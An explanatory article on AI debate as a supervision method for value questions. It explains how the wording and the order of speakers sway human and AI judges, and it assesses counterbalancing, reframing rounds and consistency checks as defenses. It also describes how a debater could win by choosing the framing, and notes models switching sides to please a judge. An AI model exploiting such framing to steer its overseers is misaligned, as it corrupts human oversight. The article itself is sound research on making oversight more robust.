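# Protocol defenses against framing in AI debates about values: counterbalancing, reframing rounds and consistency checks

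## What is a debate about values, and how can framing decide it?

AI debate is a supervision method in which two AI systems argue for opposing answers to a question and a judge, either a person or another AI system, picks the winner. Researchers developed it for cases where the systems know more or reason better than the people overseeing them, so a judge working alone could not tell a good answer from a bad one. Some debates are about questions with checkable answers, such as whether a proof contains an error. In a value debate, the answer depends on how the judge weighs competing goods, such as saving as many lives as possible and giving everyone the same chance. Two debaters can then agree on every fact and still disagree about the verdict.

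Since the middle of the twentieth century, psychologists and survey researchers have shown that people's answers change with the wording and order of what they read. If a judge's verdict does too, the debater who spoke last or described the options more cleverly may win. Four defenses, mostly borrowed from survey methodology and decision analysis, aim to reduce these effects.

### The debate game

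In the protocol that Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) propose in *AI safety via debate*, two AI systems see a question and each states an answer. The two answers may be the same. The systems then take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit. The judge reads everything and picks a winner, following an instruction such as to choose the side that said "the most useful true thing". The reward is zero-sum, meaning that one side's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each system to maximize its own chance of winning.

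Their example is a choice of vacation. One debater proposes Alaska and the other Bali. Bali looks better until the first debater points out that the traveler's passport will not arrive in time. The second replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge hears nothing about beaches or flight costs. But if both debaters are good, each will have chosen the line of argument most likely to win, so this short exchange is evidence about all the exchanges that could have taken place.

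The proposal depends on Irving and colleagues' central claim that, in the debate game, lying is harder than refuting a lie. A liar has to keep a false story consistent with everything the judge can check, while the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. If the claim holds, the best strategy for both systems is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can.

They supported the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, the study of how hard problems are to compute. Let the judge be a fast procedure *H* that reads a statement and returns 1 for true or 0 for false. A debate about question *q* then has the form

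∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1.

The first debater can win if it has an opening statement x₀ such that, whatever the second debater replies (x₁), the first has a further statement (x₂), and so on, until the judge *H* rules for the first debater. With a polynomial number of turns and perfect play, debate can solve every problem in PSPACE, the problems a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. A judge who only checks one system's answer can reach only NP, which most computer scientists believe to be much smaller. But the judge in this model is limited in speed and otherwise free of error. If *H* returned 1 for a case in one wording and 0 for the same case in an equivalent wording, perfect play would consist partly of finding the wording that wins.

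A small experiment gave the claim some practical support. Two programs argued over which handwritten digit an image showed by taking turns revealing single pixels to a judge that could see nothing else. The judge named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time from six random pixels, and 88.9% of the time from six pixels chosen by debaters who had committed to their answers in advance. Results with language are more mixed. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) cites earlier work in which non-expert human judges reached up to 88% accuracy on hard reading-comprehension questions. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports the difference stated in its title, and also finds differences between AI judges. In one of its conditions, debate raised the accuracy of GPT-5.2 as judge from 84.85% to 90.40%, while the accuracy of Claude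 Sonnet 4 fell from 85.26% to 78.95% (a drop just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance).

Every one of these percentages needs a ground truth, an independently known correct answer against which someone can score the verdict.

### When both debaters tell the truth

Suppose that each year 200 patients are at risk of dying, 100 in a city and 100 in the surrounding countryside. The health service can afford one of two plans. The City plan saves 90 of the city patients and 10 of the country patients. The Even plan saves 45 in each place. One AI system argues for the City plan and another for the Even plan.

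The City debater says that ten more people will live each year under the City plan, 100 against 90. This is true, and the Even debater cannot refute it. The Even debater answers, also truthfully, that the City plan gives a country patient a 10% chance of survival and a city patient 90%, while the Even plan gives everyone 45%. The City debater might add that a person who did not yet know where they would live would have a 50% chance under the City plan and only 45% under the Even plan. The Even debater might reply that actual patients do know where they live. The debate can continue like this for some time without either side needing to lie, so any advantage the protocol gives an honest debater over a liar helps neither side here.

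Debate is still of some use in such a case. If the City debater inflated the 90 to 95, the opponent could expose it, and a judge who had thought only about totals might learn something from hearing about the country patient's 10%. But the central claim does not cover how to weigh the facts once they are established. Irving and colleagues had doubts about this, because a single debate follows one line of argument while many judgments require combining several. They proposed that one debater summarize the balance of considerations and the other challenge any part of the summary. This works perfectly when a simple operation like addition combines the considerations, but may fail otherwise. The procedure cannot settle the choice between the two hospital plans, because the Even debater disputes that lives should be added up.

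They also conceded that one could trust debate to tell a cat from a dog in a photograph and still be skeptical about complex moral questions, and they listed experiments on value judgments with biased judges as future work. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) extends this worry by describing debate as an amplifier. Debate may improve the verdicts of a judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out, but worsen those of a judge who readily accepts whatever confirms the bias. Nobody knew which kind of judge ordinary people are, and the article called for experiments to find out.

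Such experiments are awkward to run on values because there is no correct answer to score against. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025) used subjective questions and gave its judges personas whose likely opinions could clash with the debaters' own (one persona was a vindictive person drawn to vigilante justice). The debaters were more persuasive when they argued for positions that matched their own beliefs. With factual questions, one could also check whether this extra persuasiveness moved the judge toward the truth, but subjective questions don't allow that check.

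The conflict between totals and equality also arises in practice. Ubel, DeKay and colleagues (1996), in *Cost-effectiveness analysis*, concluded that a health service may be unable to set priorities by cost effectiveness without explicitly considering equity.

### Equivalency frames, emphasis frames and order effects

*The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) separates two of the many meanings of "frame". Frames in communication are the words and emphases a speaker uses, and frames in thought are what a listener takes to be relevant. A framing effect occurs when a frame in communication changes a frame in thought. The rules of a debate can control only what the judge reads, which is the frame in communication.

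An equivalency frame is one of several logically equivalent descriptions of the same option. The standard demonstration is the disease problem in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981). Tversky and Kahneman asked 152 people to imagine an outbreak that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. Program A would save 200 people for certain. Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving no one. In this group, 72% chose A, the safe program. Another 155 people read about the same outbreak with the outcomes described as deaths. Under the safe program, 400 people would die for certain. Under the risky one, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78% chose the risky program. The programs were the same in both versions, since saving 200 of the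 600 people means that 400 die, but support for the safe one fell from 72% to 22%.

Tversky and Kahneman explained the reversal by the shape of what they called the value function, *v*, which measures how good or bad an outcome feels relative to a reference point. For gains the function flattens out as the numbers grow, so that 200 lives saved feel like more than a third of 600 lives saved:

v(200) > ⅓ · v(600).

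Each additional life saved feels like a smaller gain, so people tend to prefer the sure program when outcomes are described as lives saved. Changing "saved" to "die" moves the reference point from everyone dying to everyone living. Each additional death then feels like a smaller loss, so 400 deaths feel more than two-thirds as bad as 600, and people tend to prefer the gamble. In the full theory, people also misjudge the weight of probabilities, which in this problem pushes their choices in the same direction. Tversky and Kahneman found the pattern among university faculty and physicians as well as students.

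Small changes in wording can have a similar effect on questions that don't involve gambles. In American surveys of the 1970s that Druckman cites, 44 to 48% of respondents would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, but only about 22% would "forbid" it. AI judges have a similar problem. Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers to moral dilemmas changed when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2", a change with no moral content.

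An emphasis frame is a description that emphasizes one relevant consideration over others. Druckman reports that people tend to support more government spending on the poor when they hear that it helps the poor get ahead, and tend to oppose it when they hear that it raises taxes. Both descriptions may well be true, but they are not equivalent. In the hospital case, "The City plan saves 100 of 200 patients" and "under the City plan 100 of 200 patients die" are equivalency frames. "Which plan saves more lives?" and "Which plan gives every patient an equal chance?" are emphasis frames, and each points to a different winner.

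Ubel, Baron and Asch (2001), in *Preference for Equity As a Framing Effect*, found something similar with real respondents. In their earlier studies, most people with a fixed budget preferred to offer a less effective screening test to everyone on Medicaid (US public insurance for people with low incomes) rather than a more effective test to half of them. In the 2001 study, this preference for equity was stronger when the wider option reached the whole population than when it reached only half. This is a looser case of framing than the disease problem, because coverage changed between the scenarios, whereas only the words changed in the disease problem. Still, the result suggests that much of the preference for equity came from the word "everyone".

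An order effect is a change in the verdict caused by the order in which arguments or options appear. Druckman's example is an old survey question about whether the United States should let Communist reporters in to send home the news as they saw it. When asked only this question, 36% of respondents said yes. Among respondents first asked whether a Communist country should admit American reporters, 73% said yes to admitting Communist reporters. Druckman considers this closer to emphasis framing than to equivalency framing, because the earlier question brings to mind a new consideration, fairness between the two sides.

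The order of turns can affect a debate. In a sequential debate, the second speaker sees the first speaker's turn before replying, while in a simultaneous debate both write each round without seeing the other's turn. Irving and colleagues expected the sequential format to favor one side, and their digit experiment found a small effect, with the honest program winning 87.4% of six-pixel games when it went first and 90.4% when the liar did. They also warned that if each new statement still changes the judge's mind at the end of a debate, the method is not working.

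For moral questions, the evidence comes mainly from AI systems that argue until they agree, without a judge. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate*, had three models assign blame in 1,000 everyday quarrels from Reddit. In the simultaneous format, GPT-4.1 revised its first verdict in only 0.6 to 3.1% of cases. In the sequential format, it was the most conformist of the three. Its debates with Claude 3.7 Sonnet ended in immediate agreement nearly 90% of the time when Claude spoke first, but only 40% of the time when GPT-4.1 did. Speaking order also affected the verdicts. When GPT-4.1 opened a three-way debate and Claude spoke last, the models cleared the narrator of blame in more than 70% of the quarrels. This effect disappeared when Claude spoke second.

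By contrast, *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (2025) found that reversing the order in AI debates on moral dilemmas made no significant difference to the models' confidence or to how often they agreed. This is only partly reassuring, because the models could agree equally often in both orders but on different verdicts. Both studies used models that newer ones have since replaced, and neither shows how a separate judge would react.

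### Constructed preferences

One explanation for why wording and order have such power is that people often have no settled preference for the question to uncover. They form one while answering, which is called a constructed preference. Slovic, in *The Construction of Preference*, introduces the idea with an old joke about three baseball umpires. The first calls pitches as he sees them, the second calls them as they are, and the third says they are nothing until he calls them. Slovic sides with the third. In a study at a Las Vegas casino, players chose between a likely small win and an unlikely large one, and also named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet. Of those who chose the likely win, 87% put a higher price on the other bet, which a person with a fixed ranking of the two should not do. Simon and colleagues (2008) add that preferences which shift while someone makes a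 decision return to where they were within a week, and in one experiment within 15 minutes, as though people had built them for the occasion.

Theories of rational choice rule this out through description invariance, the requirement that equivalent descriptions of the same options lead to the same choice. People's choices in the disease problem violate this requirement. If the judge of the hospital plans has no prior view on how many lives equality is worth, the debate cannot reveal one, and the order of the speeches and the wording of the question help produce the view the judge ends up with.

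### How the frame picks the winner

A large group of judges could read each of four versions of the debate about the two plans. All four versions have the same facts, but the question emphasizes either total lives or equal chances, and either the City debater or the Even debater speaks first, with the other speaking last. The figures are invented, like the plans.

| Frame | Who opens | Judges choosing the Even plan | Majority verdict |
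|---|---|---|---|
| Total lives | City debater | 40% | City plan |
| Total lives | Even debater | 30% | City plan |
| Equal chance | City debater | 70% | Even plan |
| Equal chance | Even debater | 60% | Even plan |

Speaking last gains either side ten percentage points, which never changes the winner in this example but would in a closer contest. Changing the frame shifts the result by thirty points and changes the winner every time. The City plan wins both debates about total lives, and the Even plan wins both about equal chances. Someone who knew these figures in advance could decide the verdict by choosing which question to debate. Real effects might be smaller, because a judge in a debate hears from both sides, whereas Tversky and Kahneman's respondents each saw only one wording.

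There is no ground truth for deciding which majority is right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* suggests a way to make progress anyway, using the example of job applications. It may be unclear whether an applicant deserves an interview, but most people would agree that the answer should not depend on the applicant's name. Likewise, someone who doesn't know which hospital plan is right can still be confident that the answer does not depend on who spoke first. Emphasis frames are a harder case because they highlight relevant considerations, and Druckman denies that responding to them generally shows incompetence.

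Four defenses build on this reasoning. Counterbalancing, which is routine in survey methodology and experimental psychology, means presenting every order or frame equally often so that analysts can remove its average effect. A reframing round, an idea used in conflict resolution, is a turn in which each debater must restate the question or the opponent's case in the opponent's terms. In a consistency check, which is common in decision analysis, the organizers ask the same question in another form and look for a flip, meaning a verdict that changes when only the order or the frame has changed. Aggregation across frames, which draws on decision analysis and voting theory, uses a rule to combine the verdicts reached under several frames into one result.

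## What does balancing the order of speakers and options achieve?

Pollsters used counterbalancing long before AI debate existed. In a split ballot, they divide a sample at random, give each half a different version of a question and compare the answers. Tversky and Kahneman's disease problem worked this way. The comparison shows how much the wording or order affects the answers, and averaging the two halves with equal weight gives a result that leans toward neither version.

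The other ancestor is the Latin square, which the statistician R. A. Fisher brought into agricultural trials in the 1920s. One side of a field may have better soil, so a fertilizer tested there would look better than it was. A Latin square is a grid in which each treatment appears once in every row and once in every column, so the treatments share the good soil evenly. Experimental psychologists use the same grid with people as rows and positions in a session as columns.

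In the simplest balanced design for a debate between two plans, the organizers hold the debate twice and let each side speak last once.

### Randomizing and counterbalancing

An organizer worried that speaking last is an advantage could toss a coin to decide who does. This gives some protection, because neither debater can plan on having the advantage, and over many debates each side gets it about equally often. But a health service choosing between the City plan and the Even plan may hold only one debate, and one side will still speak last. Suppose 48% of judges would favor the Even plan if order had no influence, and speaking last adds five percentage points to either side. The Even plan then gets 53% when its debater speaks last and 43% when the City debater does, so the coin toss determines the winner. Randomizing turns the bias into noise, which doesn't help someone who has to act on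 that one verdict.

The order effect adds five points in one order and subtracts five in the other, so counterbalancing cancels it. The average of 53% and 43% is 48%, the figure without an order effect. Choosing the order by coin toss approaches the same figure slowly. Over *n* debates with independent tosses, the order effect leaves an error in the average with a standard deviation of 5/√n points, which is 2.5 points after four debates and half a point after a hundred.

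The choice therefore depends on what the verdicts are for. Someone comparing two AI systems over thousands of debates cares about averages, so randomizing the order is enough. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), a study of AI judges that score texts against a rubric, recommends random shuffling to anyone who only wants a better correlation. But a judge that favors neither position overall can still decide many individual cases by position. In the same study, switching from a fixed order to a balanced one changed the top-ranked answer in 21 to 38% of cases, even for the judge with the least bias on average.

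### Labels, turns and cases

Three things in a debate can come in different orders, and balancing one of them does nothing for the other two.

Answer labels are the easiest to balance. One plan has to be labeled "A" and appear first in the judge's instructions, but the organizers can swap the two plans. In a simultaneous debate, they can also reorder the speeches to match. Neither debater sees the other's speech for a round before writing their own, so the round reads just as well whether the Even debater's speech or the City debater's comes first.

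Speaking turns in a sequential debate are harder to balance because the second speech replies to the first. Printing the reply before the speech it answers would make the exchange incoherent, so the organizers have to hold a new debate in which the other side opens. That debate will contain different arguments, so any difference between the two verdicts combines the effect of order with chance variation in the arguments.

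When a judge hears several debates in one session, an early debate may affect how the judge sees a later one, just as the question about American reporters affected answers to a later question in the survey Druckman cites. Organizers can spread this influence across judges by using a Latin square to order the debates. With four debates W, X, Y and Z, an ordinary square may still put X right after W for most judges. The square below avoids this because each debate appears once in every position and comes right after each of the others exactly once.

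| Judge | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | W | X | Z | Y |
| 2 | X | Y | W | Z |
| 3 | Y | Z | X | W |
| 4 | Z | W | Y | X |

### The hospital debate, balanced

Averaging the two orders within each frame of the invented hospital example gives the following support for the Even plan.

| Frame | City debater opens | Even debater opens | Balanced average |
|---|---|---|---|
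| Total lives | 40% | 30% | 35% |
| Equal chance | 70% | 60% | 65% |

Counterbalancing removes the ten-point order effect from the last column, but the thirty-point gap between the frames remains. An organizer who asks which plan gives every patient an equal chance can truthfully report a counterbalanced verdict of 65 to 35 for the Even plan. A colleague who asks which plan saves more lives can report the opposite result, also truthfully and also counterbalanced.

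### When the last word is worth more to one side

The order effect cancels only if both sides gain equally from speaking last. Let *s* be the support for the Even plan without any order effect, *a* the points it gains when its own debater speaks last, and *b* the points the City plan gains when the City debater does. The two debates give *s* + *a* and *s* − *b*, and their average is

s + (a − b)/2.

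If *s* is 50%, *a* is 10 and *b* is 2, the Even plan gets 60% in one order and 48% in the other. The balanced average is 54%, so the Even plan wins what was really a tie. If *s* were 47%, the average would be 51%, and the Even plan would win although most judges would have rejected it without an order effect.

The two results cannot reveal this. Figures of 60% and 48% fit equally well with true support of 54% and a gain of six points for each side, because there are three unknowns and only two measurements. A simultaneous debate would not necessarily provide a neutral third measurement. It removes each debater's chance to reply within the round, so its result need not equal *s*. And if judges construct their preferences while reading, there may be no order-free level of support for *s* to represent.

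Comparing both plans with a third could show how much each gains from having the last word. The difference between the two orders in any pairing is the sum of the two sides' gains, which is 12 points for Even against City. If the difference is 16 points for Even against the third plan and 8 for City against it, Even gains (12 + 16 − 8)/2 = 10 points from the last word and City gains 2. This assumes that a plan gains the same amount against any opponent, which may not be true.

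Statisticians often handle order with a model instead of a plain average. *DIAL* (2026), a method for correcting AI judges, builds on the Bradley–Terry–Luce model, which gives each option a strength θ and can include a term for order. If *P* is the probability that a judge prefers the Even plan, a version for the last word would be

log(P / (1 − P)) = θ(Even) − θ(City) + δx,

where *x* is 1 when the Even debater speaks last and −1 when the City debater does. After estimating the order effect δ from many comparisons, the analyst sets it to zero and compares the strengths. This helps in lopsided contests, where plain averages go slightly wrong. If true support is 90% and the last word doubles the odds, the two orders give about 95% and 82%, which average to 88%. But a single δ still makes the last word equally valuable to both sides, so the model would not correct the 54%.

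Order effects can differ greatly between AI systems. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Deliberative Dynamics and Value Alignment in LLM Debates*, fitted a statistical model to the deliberations on Reddit quarrels described earlier. Each time another AI system had already given a verdict in the same round, the odds that GPT-4.1 would give the same verdict rose 8.7-fold. The odds rose 5.2-fold for Gemini 2.0 Flash and barely changed for Claude 3.7 Sonnet (1.05-fold).

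GPT-4.1 usually adopted Claude's verdict when it went second, while Claude mostly kept its own in that position, so averaging over both orders would probably still favor Claude. The rates of immediate agreement don't show this imbalance, because their average over the two orders happens to be close to the 66% the models reached when they answered simultaneously. Sachdeva and van Nuenen ran each experiment once and used no separate judge.

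### Carry-over

Having the same judge read both orders seems efficient because each judge serves as their own comparison, but it also allows carry-over, the influence of the first reading on the second. A person who chose the City plan ten minutes ago will remember doing so and may want to be consistent.

Suppose half of the judges in the total-lives debate first read the version that the City debater opens, and 40% of them choose the Even plan. The other half first read the version that the Even debater opens, and 30% of them choose the Even plan. Everyone then reads the other version and repeats their first answer. With both readings combined, support for the Even plan is 35% in each version, so the order effect seems to be zero, although it was ten points on the first reading. The carry-over from the first reading hides the order effect but does not change the average.

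Unequal carry-over also biases the average. If the first half repeat their answers while the second half judge afresh, support is 40% for one version and 35% for the other, so the average is 37.5% instead of 35%.

The safest remedy is to show each person only one order, or to count only their first reading, though both require more judges. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) used a stricter rule in its reading comprehension experiments. Human judges never received a question about a story they had already encountered, which left 200 usable questions. The experiments with AI judges reused the same questions, because an AI judge keeps no memory of earlier experiments. This works only if organizers start every judgment in a fresh session.

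Simon and colleagues found that shifted preferences fade, so waiting a week between readings might help people as well, though a judge might still remember the earlier vote.

### What swapping has shown in debate experiments

Khan and colleagues also provide the standard example of a swap. Their debates were simultaneous, so they showed an AI judge each transcript twice, reversing the debaters' order the second time but leaving the arguments unchanged. Human judges showed very little position bias. GPT-3.5-Turbo showed the most, and GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap, with more than 98% confidence both times. Khan and colleagues advise judging every transcript in both orders.

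Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tried this on nine sets of questions with known answers and found no significant change in average accuracy. Whether the turns were simultaneous or sequential also made no significant difference. They concluded that randomizing the position of the answers is enough. The models they tested are now outdated, but the reason for the disagreement still matters.

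Khan and colleagues kept the text of each debate and reversed its presentation order, whereas Kenton and colleagues generated new debates for the reverse order. When Khan and colleagues used a single order, the correct answer always came first, so a judge biased toward the first position would look more accurate than it was until the order was swapped. Kenton and colleagues had already randomized the position of the correct answer, so the same bias would help the correct answer half the time and hurt it the other half, barely changing average accuracy.

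*Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) makes the same point with arithmetic. If a verdict flips when the two answers are swapped, exactly one of the two verdicts is correct, so the accuracies in the two orders always add up to one on that question. Average accuracy can therefore stay the same even when many verdicts flip. Kenton and colleagues did find position bias in their judges, and more of it in debate than in the other formats they tried.

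*AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a test on values. It used 145 subjective scenarios on which the models' answers had stayed the same when the wording changed. Most were moral dilemmas, such as whether a teacher should ignore cheating by a student who has had a hard time and needs to pass. Four models debated each other in every pairing, and Claude 3.5 Haiku judged. Each side had three turns of about 200 words.

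In the simultaneous format, Carro and colleagues could show the judge each debate in both orders. In the sequential format, they held a second debate with the other model opening, which gave 290 debates per pairing. If order made no difference, the second speaker would have won about 145 of them, but it won far more in five of the six pairings (all but o3 against Gemini 2.0 Flash).

This may overstate the value of the last word, because the model that opened also chose which answer to defend. Before choosing, it read a fictional description of a judge whose opinions clashed with its own beliefs, and models often switched sides to suit that judge. The actual judge, Claude 3.5 Haiku, had instructions to be objective and tended to favor the same answer to a scenario regardless of which model argued for it.

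Suppose two models both believe the teacher should report the cheating, and each chooses to defend ignoring it when it speaks first. "Report it" is then defended second in both debates. If the judge also leans toward reporting, the second speaker wins both times, even if speaking order has no effect. Carro and colleagues rule out this kind of explanation on the grounds that each model speaks first once and argues both answers, but that is also true in this example. Their design balanced which model spoke first, but not which answer was defended first. Balancing both would take four debates for each pair of models and each scenario, so that each model argues each answer from each position.

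In an experiment with human judges, the side that spoke first had the advantage instead. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) had 369 people each read one AI debate about a detective story and name the culprit. The judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the real culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. In debates where neither side used a manipulative style, the figures were 75% and 32%.

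But there were only four stories, and the order was fixed within each. The side with the correct answer spoke first in two stories and second in the other two. The stories also differed greatly in difficulty. Among the judges who explained their choice, accuracy ranged from 29% on one story to 72% on another. With so few stories, much of the gap could arise because the two that put the correct side first happened to be easier. Liu and colleagues consider order and correctness properly separated because they balanced order across the stories, which would be reasonable if there were a hundred.

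### How often AI judges flip

Studies of AI judges that compare two written answers measure the effect of order more cleanly, because only the answers' positions change. Their rates may not carry over exactly to debates. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, tested eight judges on a benchmark of deliberately tricky comparisons. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed its verdict in 32.0% of cases when the answers swapped places. Four releases of the MiniMax M2 series did so in 11.7 to 14.7% of cases. More accurate judges changed their verdicts less often, but the newest MiniMax release had the highest rate of the four.

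Judges also differ in their position bias. *BayesJudge* (2026) reports results from swapping the order of text summaries in a benchmark. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 908 verdicts that depended on position. It chose the second summary in both orders in 794 of them and the first in both orders in only one. DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave 142 such verdicts and favored the second summary much less strongly.

GPT-4o-mini also favored the second summary, in 273 of 329 position-dependent verdicts. But in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), the same model preferred the answer presented first on 21 of 29 questions. An organizer can't look up a model's usual bias and subtract it, because the direction may change with the task.

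Overall figures can also hide position effects on individual questions. In the same study, GPT-4.1-mini preferred the first answer on 17 of 29 questions, which is consistent with chance, but 24 of the 29 questions individually showed a significant position effect. Effects in opposite directions had partly canceled across questions. That is acceptable for measuring a model's average score, but anyone who needs the answer to one question has to swap the order on that question.

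Earlier research cited in *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026) found that position bias is strongest when the two options are nearly equal in quality. In a value debate both sides may have a strong case, so swapping the order could well flip a judge's choice between the City plan and the Even plan more often than it flips choices on the benchmarks.

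## Does it help to make each debater restate the opponent's framing?

In the invented hospital debate, counterbalancing left a thirty-point gap between the two frames because each judge still saw the debate framed around only one question, about either total lives or equal chances. In a reframing round, each debater restates the other side's case, so every judge sees both questions.

Nobody appears to have tested making debaters restate each other's framing in an AI debate about values. The evidence comes from experiments on people, from AI systems that answer questions without an opponent, and from AI debates about programming and logic.

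### How the round works

The round has to follow the opening speeches, because until then there is no case to restate. It should come before the rebuttals, so that the judge hears a fair version of each frame before anyone attacks it. For the hospital debate, the rules could be as follows.

1. Both debaters write an opening speech without seeing the other's.
2. Each debater restates the opponent's case in at most 100 words. The restatement must include the question the opponent wants the judge to answer, the consideration the opponent thinks should decide it, and the opponent's best reason. It may not include a rebuttal or a distancing phrase such as "my opponent claims".
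3. The opponent accepts the restatement or points to a specific omission or distortion. The debater who wrote it gets one chance to revise.
4. If the opponent still objects, a referee who has no part in the verdict compares the restatement with the opponent's opening speech.
5. If the referee upholds the objection, the judge reads the opponent's own 100-word summary instead, and the debater who failed loses 100 words of rebuttal. Otherwise the restatement stands.
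6. The judge reads both restatements and then the rebuttals, and gives a verdict.

The opponent checks the restatement first because it knows its own case best. A referee is also needed because debaters trained to win may restate badly or refuse to approve a fair restatement. A debater that fails the check loses some of its allotted words rather than the whole debate, since it may still be defending the better plan. The referee's job is also easier than the judge's, because comparing two short texts doesn't require a view on how many lives equality is worth.

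Qualitative researchers do something similar in a "member check", when they restate what an interviewee told them and ask whether they got it right.

### Three versions of the round

The rules above follow a principle that the mathematician and peace researcher Anatol Rapoport set out in *Fights, Games, and Debates* (1960). Under this principle, each side must state the other's case to the other's satisfaction before arguing its own. Rapoport credited the idea to the psychotherapist Carl Rogers, and the negotiation expert William Ury traces a similar rule to theologians at the medieval University of Paris.

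Suppose the City debater's first attempt is "The Even plan is for people who would rather share out deaths fairly than prevent them." The Even debater would reject this. A revision it could accept might read:

> Should a patient's chance of survival depend on where they live? The City plan gives city patients a 90% chance and country patients 10%. The Even plan gives both 45%. Ten more people die each year under the Even plan, and its supporters count that as a real loss. But they believe a public health service owes every patient the same chance, and that it must not give up on country patients to save more people overall.

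The City debater has conceded nothing here and can still argue that ten lives a year is too many to lose. Rapoport also wanted debaters to state the "region of validity" of the opponent's position, meaning the conditions under which it is right. (He pointed out that even "black is white" is right if the speaker is describing a photographic negative.) The City debater might add that equal chances should decide between two plans that save the same number of people, so that the judge knows exactly where the disagreement begins.

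The rule is hard to follow. In *Remarks on Anatol Rapoport's Paper* (1961), Marshall Wood endorsed Rapoport's principles but complained of a "wide discrepancy" between them and Rapoport's comments on Wood's work.

Another version of the round has each debater argue for its own plan by the opponent's standard. The City debater could write:

> If equal chances matter most, we should choose a plan before anyone knows where they will live. Each plan then gives everyone an equal chance, which is 50% under the City plan and 45% under the other.

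The Even debater has no comparable move. By the standard of total lives its plan loses, and the best it can truthfully write is something like this:

> The Even plan saves 90 lives for every 100 that the City plan saves. If all that counts is the total, the Even plan is worse, but only by ten patients in 200.

So this version favors whichever side can argue its case well in the opponent's terms. A judge might conclude from the Even debater's poor performance that the case is weak, although nobody defends equal chances by claiming that they maximize the total. The exercise is still informative, because a plan that wins by both standards has a stronger claim than one that wins only by its own.

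In the remaining version, the debaters agree on a joint neutral description, which the judge reads before anything else:

> Each year 100 city patients and 100 country patients are at risk of dying. Under Plan 1, 90 city patients and 10 country patients live, while 10 city patients and 90 country patients die. Under Plan 2, 45 live and 55 die in each place. In total, 100 live under Plan 1 and 90 under Plan 2. The service can afford one plan.

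This works well against equivalency frames because it gives the survivors and the deaths together. It also drops the slightly flattering name "Even plan". It helps less with emphasis frames, because the debaters can agree to include both the totals and the chances, but the description gives no reason to care about either, so the judge has to choose a standard without help. Phyllis Lassner, a professor of women's studies, made a related complaint in 1990 about textbooks that told students to put both sides of a dispute in neutral words. She and her students thought that such wording suppressed part of what angry or marginalized people were trying to say.

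Rapoport's rule therefore seems the best fit for a value debate, because it keeps the opponent's reasons. The debaters could write a joint description first with little extra work.

### What considering the other side does to people

*Considering the Opposite* (Lord, Lepper and Preston, 1984) is the best-known evidence that people judge better when they consider the other side. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty read two studies of whether it deters murder, one finding that it does and the other that it doesn't. Participants with no special instructions rated the study they agreed with as better research and became more convinced of what they already believed. Asking people to be as fair and objective as possible did little to reduce this bias. It largely disappeared in another group, who had to ask themselves at each step whether they would have rated the study the same way if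 it had found the opposite.

In a second experiment, participants chose questions to find out about a stranger's personality. People tend to pick questions that fit the hypothesis they start with, but participants did this less when the materials drew attention to the opposite possibility. Again, this reduced the bias more than asking participants to be unbiased.

These results suggest that giving a judge something specific to consider works better than a general instruction to be fair. But the participants in the death penalty experiment were assessing research methods, which can be better or worse regardless of what a study finds. A judge of the hospital plans has no equivalent standard.

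Role reversal, in which two people in a dispute each present the other's position, is closer to Rapoport's rule. Morton Deutsch, David W. Johnson and other psychologists ran experiments on it, mostly in the late 1960s and 1970s, and found that its success depended on the issue and the situation. According to a summary of the classic studies in a negotiation text carried by Tingclass, a language-learning site, role reversal can improve understanding and bring positions together when they are already compatible, but may sharpen the perceived differences when they are not. In a 1983 review, Stephen Weiss-Wik advised caution for a similar reason, suggesting that the technique may work best on illusory conflicts. The conflict between the hospital debaters is real, because each could understand the other perfectly and still want a different plan.

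More recent work shows some benefits for participants. In *The power of being heard*, Bruneau and Saxe paired Mexican immigrants with White Americans in Arizona, and Palestinians with Israelis. One person in each pair described the difficulties of life in their society, and the other summarized the description. The immigrants' and Palestinians' attitudes toward the other group improved more when they described their difficulties, while the White Americans' and Israelis' attitudes improved more when they summarized. The War Prevention Initiative, summarizing a 2016 article on mediation, also attributes better feelings between the parties partly to feeling heard.

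None of this transfers easily to AI debate, where a third party decides the outcome. Whether the Even debater feels heard makes no difference to the hospital decision. The rhetoric textbook that popularized Rogers's ideas in 1970 recommended them for disputes between two parties who are trying to change each other's minds, and treated them as out of place in a criminal trial, where both sides address a court. AI debaters likewise address a judge, so the case for a reframing round has to rest on how the restatement helps the judge.

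An organizer could ask the judge to do the restating, but the evidence on this is discouraging. In Little (1972), *Counterargumentation Inhibition as a Mediator of the Role-Playing--Attitude-Change Relationship*, people who improvised a speech or a letter against their own opinion changed their attitudes no more than people in more passive conditions, and if anything thought of more counterarguments. The Institute for Public Relations describes later experiments in which people came up with arguments against their own view. Those who first imagined themselves as an opponent shifted less than those who just produced the arguments. People shifted more when they imagined someone who shared their values but disagreed about the policy.

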